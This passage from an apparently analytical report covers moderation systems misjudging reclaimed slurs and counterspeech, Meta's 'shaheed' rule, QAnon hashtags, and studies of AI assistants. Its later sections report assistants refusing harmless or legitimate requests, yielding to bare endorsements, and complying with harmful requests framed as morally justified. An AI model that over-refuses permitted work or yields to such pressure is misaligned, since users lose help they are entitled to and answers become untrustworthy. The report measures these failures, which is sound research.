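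Chance and Chang (*Policy Over Purpose*, 2026) examined whether its likely successors do better. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur and a misogynistic one. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense and the rest used it to disparage someone.

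The audit covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general language models, including GPT-4o. Some of these only label a text as safe or unsafe, so Chance and Chang counted a flag as labelling the slur derogatory. Agreement with the community's labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. For the n-word, only one system did better than chance, scoring 0.04. Agreement was highest for the misogynistic slur.

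WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers designed it to judge requests to an AI assistant rather than posts like these, so Chance and Chang caution against concluding that it fails at its intended task. Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, but it gave many derogatory posts with the misogynistic slur hate scores near zero.

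Written policies explain only some of the false positives. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly mentions racial slurs, so a system that follows it closely might flag a reclaimed one. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which reclaimed use doesn't do. Yet Llama Guard 3 flagged many reclaimed posts, nearly always as hate. It seems to misapply its policy, so rewriting the policy might not help.

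Chance and Chang then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The average gap between the two groups therefore widened somewhat, although Chance and Chang describe the change as a uniform shift that did not make the system better at telling them apart. The added sentence also makes ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

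Definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" improved the results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but worsened them for Llama 3 and a model called WildChat. Words from the definition of reclaimed use also appeared in the models' explanations for calling a post derogatory. An explanation that mentions pride and camaraderie is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood how the community uses a word.

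The comparison put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the annotators had to assume that each post's author belonged to the group in question, and the basic prompt left this assumption out. The prompt with definitions included it, so the improvement may come partly from that extra information. Platforms usually don't know an author's identity either, so a rule that excused members of a group would require them to find out or guess.

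These posts test how systems respond to slurs, which shows little about how they respond to moral vocabulary. A system that flags an affectionate use of the n-word might not flag a plain statement that Black people deserve respect.

### Commercial services and their errors

The audits of anti-sexist speech and reclaimed slurs used small collections, and some tested systems that no platform would choose for moderation. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services that companies sell or give away.

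The audit used four public collections of text. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain a lot of implicit hate, and much of ToxiGen is machine-written. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain more explicit hate, and the texts in Civil Comments are longer than those in HateXplain. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

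| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6% / 33%* | 9% / 53% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% |

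*Probably a misprint, since the accuracy given for this test implies a miss rate of about 54%.

Only Amazon's service kept both error rates below 10%, and only on Civil Comments. Google's service flagged the largest share of harmless text in every collection. In ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost none of the harmless text but missed three-quarters of the hate.

Some of these errors come from the threshold a service uses to flag text. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it ranked most hateful texts above most harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would have made that service useful there. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

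Results also differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385. Even if it caught all 200 hateful texts, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the services flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and missed implicit hate against them in particular. To find out why, they estimated how much each word contributed to a score and swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical neutral sentences. They conclude that the services often rely on identity terms such as "black" when they predict hate. This would explain why the same group can suffer from both errors, since a harmless post about being gay uses a word that raises the score, while an attack on gay people made through hints avoids it.

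The services also over-moderated counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, according to the audit. But the rates in the table cover all the harmless text in each collection, so they aren't error rates for counterspeech or moral speech. Companies may have changed the services since 2024, and they may have trained some of them on these public collections, which would inflate the scores.

### When counterspeech is hostile

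A defender of these systems might reply that some counterspeech is correctly flagged. For example, "Crawl back under your rock, you racist scum" condemns racism but is rude enough to meet Perspective's definition of toxic.

The best evidence for this response comes from *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate and used a language model to identify replies that opposed the hate. On average, Perspective scored these replies as 88% more toxic than other non-hateful replies in the same forums, and it scored hateful replies even higher.

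Counterspeech often quotes the post it answers, so the researchers checked whether borrowed words caused its high toxicity scores. They removed quoted text from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with neutral terms and scored the replies again. The average scores hardly changed, so quotations and common slurs explain little of the high toxicity in these forums.

Much of what remains is probably real hostility, since people who enter a hate forum to argue are likely to be angry. But Perspective is also one of the systems accused of misjudging counterspeech, and Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that it may have other biases they didn't correct for. Their edits left in identity terms and accusations such as "racist" and "disgusting", which could raise the score even in a calm sentence. Human ratings of the edited replies would help show how much of the score reflects hostility.

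The researchers' method of finding counterspeech may also have raised the figure. They set their detector to avoid false positives, which probably favours blunt replies over subtle ones. Even so, about 19% of a checked sample of detections was not counterspeech. If some of that was hate speech, it would have raised the average.

Counterspeech's 88% higher average toxicity score also doesn't mean that most of it would be removed. If the other replies averaged 0.20, for example, counterspeech would average about 0.38, well below the 0.7 at which Hickey and colleagues called a reply toxic.

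To study the effects of counterspeech, the researchers also matched 16,513 sets of three newcomers who had posted hate speech. In each set, one received counterspeech, one received a different reply and one received no reply. Counterspeech was associated with a fall of about two percentage points in the chance that a newcomer would post in another thread of the forum. For toxic counterspeech alone, the result was too uncertain to show whether it helped or backfired, but more toxic replies were more likely to receive a toxic answer. The study is observational, and newcomers who left may have kept their views or moved to another site. Still, it suggests that a filter that removes calm counterspeech may remove useful speech, while the case for protecting hostile counterspeech is weaker.

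Whether a flag on an angry reply is an error depends on the rule. Flagging "racist scum" is correct under a rule against rudeness but a false positive under a rule against attacks on people for their race or religion. Oh and Downey (2025), in *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?*, object to rules against rudeness. They distinguish incivility from intolerance and criticise the assumption, which they find in Perspective, that democratic conversation must be civil.

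Some civility rules are still legitimate despite their objection. A support forum for teenagers may reasonably remove insults no matter who posts them. But it should say that it removed them for breaking a rule about tone, and not tell someone who condemned racism that they posted hate.

### Which feature triggers the flag

A post that condemns harm may contain moral words, a slur, a quotation, an identity term and angry language all at once. To separate their effects, a tester could add one at a time to a plain report, as in these invented sentences:

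| Feature added | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | The landlord turned my family away because of where we come from. |
| Vice language | It was cruel and unjust of the landlord to turn my family away because of where we come from. |
| Virtue language | Human dignity matters, and the landlord turned my family away because of where we come from. |
| Identity term | The landlord turned my Muslim family away because of where we come from. |
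| Quotation | The landlord said "we don't want vermin here" and turned my family away because of where we come from. |
| Anger | The bloody landlord turned my damn family away because of where we come from. |

If a system flags the second sentence more often than the first across many such sets, the accusation is a likely cause. Comparing the second and third would show whether the system treats accusation and praise differently. The tester would also need versions that combine two features, because a system might allow "Muslim" and "cruel" separately but flag a sentence that contains both.

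The audits have isolated some of these features. Hartmann and colleagues changed only identity terms. The clearest evidence on quotations is still HateCheck, in which all three main classifiers wrongly flagged most sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. Hickey and colleagues removed quotations and slurs together, so their results show how much toxicity remains without both, but not the separate effect of each. None of these audits added or removed moral words alone. The tweet about "misogynist slurs" may have been labeled "sexist" because of its accusation, the word "misogynist" or the mention of slurs.

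The topic of a text can also matter when its wording is neutral. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked language models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and ran the same passages through OpenAI's moderation service. Depending on the system, between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages led to a refusal or a flag. Angry or moralising language is an unlikely cause, because Wikipedia's style is encyclopedic. The rates also changed over time. GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, so an audit's results may not hold a month later. GPT-5 flagged less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which suggests that developers can reduce this kind of error.

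The right fix depends on why the system flagged the post. If it mistook quoting a slur for using it, examples that teach the distinction can help, as Kristina Gligorić and others found in 2024. If it flagged the post because it contains identity terms, developers can add harmless texts with those terms to the training data. Recognizing a reclaimed slur often requires information outside the text, and Chance and Chang suggest sending such posts to human reviewers and involving the communities concerned. If the system flagged a post for anger, it may have identified the anger correctly, and the platform then has to decide whether its rules allow people to be angry about how others have treated them.

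## Platform decisions about words with moral or religious meaning

A classifier can apply a rule correctly and still remove harmless posts if the rule is based on a misreading of a word. This happened with Meta's rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". Platforms had a different problem in 2020, when believers in a conspiracy theory began to spread "Save the Children", a slogan almost anyone would support.

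### The rule on "shaheed"

Meta keeps a secret list, based partly on US government lists, of "designated" people and organisations that it bans from Facebook and Instagram, including terrorists, hate groups and criminal organisations. Until December 2023, it also banned users from praising anyone in the most dangerous tier of the list. Its instructions to moderators gave "hero", "brave", "martyr" and heart emojis as examples of praise, according to its request for advice on the policy (Meta, 2023).

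Meta presumed that "shaheed" meant "martyr", so it removed any post that called a designated person "shaheed". Users could apply the word to anyone else. Meta normally let users mention a designated person to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn them, but it did not allow these exceptions for "shaheed". A news outlet could quote someone using the word, but couldn't use it in its own voice. Each removal gave the user a severe "strike", and a few of these could lead to suspension.

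In December 2023, Meta replaced its ban on praise with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references". Glorification includes claiming that a designated group's violence is morally justified, which the ban on praise had already covered. Meta continued to remove "shaheed", but deleted the only example in its public rules that had suggested it did so.

### Why the word led to so many removals

Meta estimated in its request that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. According to a footnote, the company based this on feedback from its policy experts and moderators and had not run a statistical analysis. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states the estimate as fact. Meta had better evidence for a narrower claim. In its analysis of content it had reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022, "shaheed" was the largest single category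 of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. Meta did not publish the number of posts.

Meta funds the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently. The Board's March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, describes how widely the meaning of "shaheed" varies. It can mean bearing witness, and it is also a first name and a surname. People use it for those who die while performing a religious duty, serving their country or fighting for a cause, and for victims of violence or natural disasters. The New Zealand government used the plural, "shuhada", for the people killed in the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings. Many other languages have borrowed the word, and in Pakistan, reporters use it even for people designated as dangerous whose ideology they reject.

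The Oversight Board said the rule caused two kinds of unnecessary removal. Moderators correctly applied it to posts that didn't praise anyone, such as a complaint about the state of a road named after a designated person. It also encouraged them to react to the word without reading the context, so they wrongly removed posts about people who weren't on the list. An accuracy check would count only the second kind as mistakes. Better training could reduce those, but only a new rule could prevent the first kind.

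### The Board's test

Meta had been reconsidering its rule on the word "shaheed" since 2020. It consulted 44 outside experts and organisations but couldn't agree internally on a replacement. In February 2023 it gave the Oversight Board three options: keep the rule, allow the word only in contexts such as news reporting, or allow it unless the post also contained another violation or a "signal of violence". The Board chose a version of the third option, partly because moderators wouldn't have to establish a permitted context before leaving a post up. Meta had warned that checking for those contexts first would be harder to apply consistently and cause more errors.

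Meta proposed six signals of violence. The Board accepted two: a picture of a weapon, and a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon or that others should. It narrowed a third, references to real-world violence, so that it covers only attacks Meta has designated. It rejected military language and references to arson, looting or property damage as too broad. It also rejected calls for violence as redundant, because another policy already bans them. A post can stay up even when a signal is present if it reports on, neutrally discusses or condemns the person it refers to.

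The table applies both rules to posts about a designated man. The first two examples are the Board's.

| Post | Old rule | Board's test |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint about a road named after "Shaheed" and the man's name | Remove | Keep |
| A government press release confirming the death of the "shaheed" | Remove | Keep |
| The word "shaheed" on a photo of him with a rifle, with no other text | Remove | Remove |
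| The same photo and word in a neutral news report | Remove | Keep |
| "He is a shaheed, and he was right to bomb them." | Remove | Remove |

The test is less clear about praise that mentions neither weapons nor an attack. "Our shaheed taught us what loyalty means" contains none of the three signals, and it praises the man's character without defending his violence. Meta could still remove it as an "unclear reference", a category that includes positive remarks about designated people. The decision would depend on how a moderator interpreted the writer's intent, which the old rule was meant to avoid.

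The Board also warned Meta not to apply its conclusions automatically to the English word "martyr", which has a narrower range of meanings.

### The security argument

A minority of the Board disagreed. Some pointed out that terrorist organisations use "shaheed" to glorify people who commit violence, which can help these groups radicalise and recruit others. This is plausible, given the martyr stories in Islamic State's recruitment videos. Others argued that nobody had good data on either the harm or the number of unnecessary removals, so Meta should err on the side of safety. Some preferred the second option as a compromise.

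Outside groups raised similar concerns. Some, including CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, warned the Board about terrorist propaganda and violence against Jewish people. CyberWell's *Shaheed* describes the group's 2023 submission as "backed by data" from its analysts' checks. Others feared that many individually minor posts could together make terrorism seem normal.

Meta acknowledged that it had no concrete data connecting this kind of speech with violence, but it found three court cases that linked the word "shaheed" to terrorism offences. In Denmark and the United States, the defendants had written in private messages that they wanted to die as a "shaheed". These remarks may be good evidence of what the men intended, but they were talking about themselves, and the rule covered only statements about designated individuals. In the third case, an Israeli court convicted the poet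 Dareen Tatour of incitement, partly over a poem that urged people to follow "the caravan of martyrs". A higher court later overturned the part of her conviction that concerned the poem.

The word could still be harmful even without a proven link, because a gradual effect on thousands of readers would be very hard to detect. The opposing claim that removals may be counterproductive is also unproven. The Oversight Board cites United Nations reporting that exclusion and perceived injustice help drive extremism, but that reporting doesn't show that losing a post has this effect. The majority's best argument is that Meta had already admitted removing harmless speech, and that its other rules would still cover incitement, recruitment and open celebration of attacks.

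The Board delayed its opinion after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and commissioned research on how people used the word during the war in Gaza. Of more than 12,000 public posts, only two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no designated person or organisation.

This result offers limited reassurance because researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta was removing posts that called designated people "shaheed". The sample therefore consists largely of uses that the old rule already allowed. It shows that the word is often harmless, but not how often people who apply it to a Hamas commander mean to praise him.

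### What Meta changed

Meta tested the Board's three signals on a sample of real posts from countries where the word is common. Initial results indicated that the signals caught the "most potentially harmful content" without restricting speech too much. In July 2024, Meta accepted the new test in full (*PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, 2024). It did not publish the sample size, how many harmful posts the signals missed, or who decided which posts were harmful.

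By October 2024, Meta had told the Board that its instructions to moderators were complete. It expected to update its public rules in 2025, but in its report on the second half of that year, it described the update as unfinished. Moderators had therefore spent more than a year applying a test that users couldn't find in the Community Standards.

The Oversight Board measured the effect by counting posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. It compared March–August 2024 with October 2024–April 2025 and found that the daily number rose by 19.5%. The 31,498 posts it collected imply an increase from about 72 a day to about 86.

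The new rule may have caused some of this increase, but news events may have contributed too. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in mid-October. Both deaths would have led many people to use the word even without the new rule. A comparison with another platform, or with a related word that Meta had not restricted, would have helped to separate the two causes.

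The count also includes every use of the word, not just references to designated people. It doesn't show how many of the additional posts were harmless, how many praised an attacker or how many posts Meta still removed.

### "Save the Children" and QAnon

QAnon began with anonymous posts on the message board 4chan in 2017. Its followers believed that a secret group of Satan-worshipping paedophiles, including leading Democrats and Hollywood stars, was trafficking children, and that Donald Trump was fighting it. In the summer of 2020, many began campaigning under the hashtags #SaveTheChildren and #SaveOurChildren.

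The slogan let people join without accepting, or even knowing about, the rest of the theory. A parent might first see a post claiming that 800,000 children go missing in the United States every year. The figure comes from a real estimate for 1999, but most of those children had run away or were missing because of a misunderstanding. Only about 115 were victims of the kind of stranger kidnapping the posts suggested. Someone alarmed by the number might join a group about trafficking, where other members shared videos about the supposed conspiracy. Neither the slogan nor the first post was abusive or mentioned QAnon.

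Platforms mostly acted against QAnon's accounts and groups. In July 2020, Twitter said it had removed more than 7,000 accounts. Facebook removed more than 790 groups in August, and in October it banned all groups, pages and Instagram accounts that represented QAnon, even if they didn't discuss violence. The ban did not cover every post by individual believers.

Facebook also tried restricting the words people used. It briefly blocked #SaveTheChildren in August. It later directed people who searched for certain child-safety hashtags to reliable information, and in late October it limited the distribution of #SaveOurChildren. Restrictions on a hashtag affect everyone who uses it, including survivors of abuse and people raising money for real charities.

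Save the Children, a charity founded in 1919, had to explain that it had no connection with the campaigns using its name. In July 2020, a false conspiracy claim also spread that the furniture company Wayfair was selling trafficked children through listings for expensive cabinets. Polaris, which then ran the US trafficking hotline, reported that the resulting flood of calls and messages made it harder to help people who needed support.

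Marc-André Argentino, who was studying QAnon at Concordia University, identified 114 Facebook groups that presented themselves as opposing child trafficking but were full of QAnon content. Their membership grew by more than 3,000% after July 2020, which is good evidence that the slogan "Save the Children" helped them attract people. But Argentino chose the groups because of their QAnon content, so his sample doesn't indicate what share of all posts with the slogan included QAnon claims. Joining a group also doesn't show that someone believed what they read there.

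Meta could narrow its rule on "shaheed" because moderators could also check whether the person described was on a list, whether a weapon was visible and whether the post mentioned a designated attack. A post that said only "Save the Children" gave them nothing similar to check. It could come from a charity, a worried parent or a committed QAnon believer, and the conspiracy claim might appear only in a linked video or another post in the group. Removing QAnon groups avoided punishing everyone who used the slogan, but it couldn't reach believers who moved to an ordinary parenting group and left out the name "QAnon".

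### What platform data can't show

Outsiders can't calculate the true miss rate for either case, because they would need to know how many harmful posts a platform left up and how many it caught. They could estimate the first number by labelling a random sample of public posts, although this would leave out private groups and messages. But they can't see the posts that the platform removed. If 100 posts that glorify an attacker are still online, outsiders can't tell whether Meta removed 900 others and missed 10%, or removed only 100 and missed half.

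Published totals don't solve the problem, because they combine correct and mistaken removals and usually cover a whole policy. The Board asked Meta to publish the accuracy of the classifiers it uses for dangerous organisations and individuals, in a form comparable across languages or regions. Meta refused, though it said it had begun to measure accuracy internally for different violations within the policy. It later planned to give the Board a confidential overview of accuracy across several policies. In the same report, Meta cited limited resources in declining to develop a way to track how common antisemitic, Islamophobic and homophobic attacks are.

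According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to remove less. The figure doesn't cover most of the world's Arabic speakers, and it doesn't necessarily mean that decisions became more accurate. If 10% of a platform's removals are wrong and it cuts removals from 1,000 a day to 250 without changing that rate, its mistaken removals fall by 75%, from 100 to 25, but it may miss far more harmful posts.

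Appeal numbers don't reliably show how accurate moderation decisions are. People sent the Oversight Board more than 558,000 appeals in 2024, but only 6% came from the Middle East and North Africa, and the policy on dangerous organisations and individuals was not among the five that led to the most appeals to restore content. This could mean that there were few wrongful removals under the policy, or that people didn't know they could appeal or didn't expect to win.

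Even complete data from Meta would depend on the rule its moderators were applying. Under the old policy, an audit would have counted removing the complaint about the road as correct and leaving it online as a miss.

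## How assistants respond to moral reasons and moral topics

Moderators judge posts that people have already written, whereas an AI assistant also writes text and gives advice. People may include a moral reason when they ask for help, such as "It's my duty to protect my family from him." An assistant may give such a reason too much weight, or refuse a harmless request because of an alarming word or a sensitive topic. Few studies measure both errors, and fewer still vary the moral wording of a request.

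### Pressure on moral answers

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether language models change their answers when told what other people think. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a 2021 benchmark that labels one answer to each question as correct. The researchers then added a note saying, without giving a reason, that experts or a share of respondents had chosen a particular answer. They varied the note's source, strength and direction, and tried three sets of instructions, which made 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses.

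A note can improve an answer or spoil it, so Kim and Flanigan measured both effects. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the note favours the wrong one. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the note favours the right one. They call the ratio of the two "compliance asymmetry":

A = BCR / HCR

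A model that follows good advice more readily than bad advice has an A above 1. With the most strongly worded notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong factual answers and abandoned 6.4% of its correct ones, for an A of about 3.3. On moral questions it corrected 15.3% and abandoned 13.1%, for an A of 1.17. Across the nine models, A averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish helpful from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

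The factual average depends heavily on three models with an A above 2. Dividing the average BCR by the average HCR gives 1.26 instead of 1.58. Three other models followed misleading notes slightly more often than helpful ones. The difference between factual and moral questions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, one-sided test).

The moral result has a more serious problem: before seeing any note, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Helpful and misleading notes both oppose the model's first answer. If that answer is unrelated to the label, the split between "correct" and "wrong" answers is random, and a model will abandon both equally often. An A near 1 is then almost inevitable, however carefully the model weighs advice.

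Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguity by keeping only questions on which at least seven of the nine models first gave the same answer. The moral A was still close to 1, at 0.94. But the published counts imply that even on these questions, the models' answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time. That would be strange if the models were all judging the same moral question, since they agreed so often with one another. Several models might have tended to pick the same letter regardless of the question, which would produce this pattern because each letter was correct half the time.

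The evidence that the models yield to endorsements at all is better. Strong misleading notes made them abandon an average of 37.1% of their "correct" moral answers, with rates from 10.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68.2% for GPT-4o mini. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised the average to 50.7%. Telling the models to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered the average to 16.3%, but they also corrected fewer "wrong" answers. All nine models are well out of date, and the notes cited expert opinion rather than appealing to care or duty.

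### Arguments about moral dilemmas

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested models with arguments instead of bare endorsements. They used 78 dilemmas with no agreed answer, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first gave their view on a seven-point scale, then read a persuasive argument for a different position and answered again.

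The models closed roughly 30–50% of the gap when an argument favoured a position one or two points from their own answer, but only 7–24% when the position was at least four points away. Adjusting for the arguments' quality ratings, length and tone changed the estimated effect of distance by no more than 19%, so the difference wasn't simply due to distant arguments being weaker. A smaller percentage can still be an equally large change, since closing either 40% of a two-point gap or 20% of a four-point gap moves the answer by 0.8 points.

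The supposed source of a view also affected whether GPT-4o preferred it. Wang and Koch chose a position that the model had not favoured and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred that position in 91% of cases when it was described as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when it was described as the user's and 17% when it was described as another AI's. GPT-5.4 preferred the position in only 12% of cases even when it was described as the model's own. A false claim about what a model said earlier is no reason to change a moral view, so the newer model's resistance looks like an improvement.

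In a third experiment, each model debated with three copies of itself, which argued for positions the researchers had assigned. When all three copies disagreed with the original model, the two less capable models lost most of their confidence in their first answer in 91.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for five models that were more capable. The more capable models were mostly newer too, so the study can't separate the effects of ability and more recent training.

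Yielding wasn't necessarily a mistake in these experiments, because the dilemmas had no right answer. A model might also change its view on breaking promises without becoming more willing to help with a crime. Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) studied harmful requests directly in *Moral Combat* and found that presenting refused requests as morally justified raised compliance in five models.

Saying that a request would help other people may, by itself, have little effect on whether a model refuses it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, refused 74.8% of the versions that would help other people and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. The result is compatible with a real refusal rate up to about 11 percentage points lower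 for the versions that would help others. The comparison covered only one model and tested claimed purposes, not virtue words.

### Harmful material in harmless tasks

A user can also supply a harmful text and ask for an ordinary task, such as translation. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine such tasks and gave every combination to nine models. They counted a reply as harmful if OpenAI's moderation service flagged it.

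| Model | Replies flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 | 43.8% |
| Vicuna | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% |
| Gemma | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 | 4.3% |

Newer models weren't consistently more cautious. GPT-5.2 produced more flagged replies than GPT-4 Turbo, and Llama 3, from 2024, produced the fewest.

How often the models produced harmful content depended on both the task and the subject of the text. Across the models, 51.2% of translations contained harmful content, compared with 7.1% of replies to a task that asked for new posts on the text's topic. Hateful texts led to a flagged reply in about one task in ten on average, and graphically violent texts did so in more than half.

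Chu and colleagues argue that a morally aware assistant would stop when it found harmful material, and they compare it with a professional translator who must refuse work that could harm the public. The comparison has limits, because a court or the recipient of a threat needs an accurate translation of it. An accurate translation of a hateful text is still hateful, so a flag on the translation may only show that the model did the job properly. The requests didn't say who wanted the translation or why, so these figures measure how willing the models were to translate harmful text and can't show whether they were wrong to do so.

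The measurements are also approximate. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful texts, and the moderation service's labels matched those of human annotators on only about 80% of a sample of replies. The researchers did not vary the moral wording of the tasks or the texts, so the study can't show whether models are more likely to polish a hateful essay if it praises loyalty.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

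Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically in 2023, when Röttger and others who had made HateCheck released *XSTest*. Its 250 harmless questions include the alarmingly worded prompts that Karne used. In one setting, Meta's Llama 2 dismissed questions about how to "blow up a balloon" or "hammer in a tack" as not meaningful. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. Karne found a similar weakness in guard models, which reacted to explicit wording.

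*OR-Bench* (2024) used an automated process to write about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't. Examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that OR-Bench found a correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless prompts. At that time, the easiest way to make a model safer was apparently to make it refuse more requests of all kinds.

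Jordan tested six more recent models in August 2026. The table shows how often each model itself refused prompts that the benchmark's makers labelled harmless. FalseReject is a newer set of questions that look harmful, and OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult part of OR-Bench.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
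| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

The models have nearly solved XSTest, but its questions have been public for years and developers may have trained on them. Over-refusal remains common on the harder sets. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because the prompts more closely resemble harmful requests and people could reasonably disagree about a few of the labels.

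The table leaves out requests that were blocked before reaching the model. Anthropic's separate safety classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5. Counting those blocks raises Opus 5's refusal rate from 6.2% to 23.6%, moving it from the lowest of the six to the third highest. The blocks made up nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on that test, and retraining the model to refuse less would not reduce them.

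Counting refusals by searching for common refusal phrases was unreliable here, as in Mishra and colleagues' study. Across all of Jordan's benchmarks, including the harmful prompts, the search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%. Two other language models that read its replies put the rate at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model tended to refuse more conversationally.

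Whether a model refuses a request can depend more on the form of help the user wants than on the subject. Jordan took 265 requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, all for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. When Jordan rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263. This could explain why a model will discuss civil disobedience but decline to draft a leaflet for a sit-in, although Jordan did not test that example.

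Models still refuse many requests on some subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20% of biology prompts that the researchers wrote as legitimate research requests, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these legitimate prompts but 51.9% of borderline ones, so its refusal rate did not simply rise with risk.

A single word can cause a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that small open models often refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across the eight models they tested. Replacing a word that had little influence changed the rate by at most 2 points.

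Zhang and colleagues also added alarming words to the end of harmless prompts that one of these models, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. This raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. In nearly every refusal, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it was often refusing a question it had misread. The words with the strongest effect were sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, not moral vocabulary. The study's ranking of 71,583 words could show whether words such as "purity" or "martyr" also make refusal more likely.

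None of these over-refusal results includes a separate rate for religious, ethical or activist requests. A model's score on XSTest or FalseReject therefore doesn't show whether it will help write a sermon about sin or a speech against a government.

### Requests to break unjust rules

The closest evidence on activist and religious requests comes from Pattison, Manuali and Lazar's main experiment, which tested how models respond when a user has a good moral reason to break a rule. Its 1,290 invented requests involve governments, employers, landlords, families, faith groups and other authorities. In one, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The reasons include conscientious objection, civil disobedience, and the rule being absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone without the right to impose it. In the control cases, the rule is fair and the user has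 no good reason to break it.

Pattison and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply contained practical advice on getting around the rule. Replies from 18 model configurations failed to help in 75.4% of the cases where there was a good reason to get around it. That figure includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or a legal route instead of what the user had asked for, so the rate of flat refusals was lower. Someone facing an unjust eviction may find a referral to a lawyer more useful than a way around the rule.

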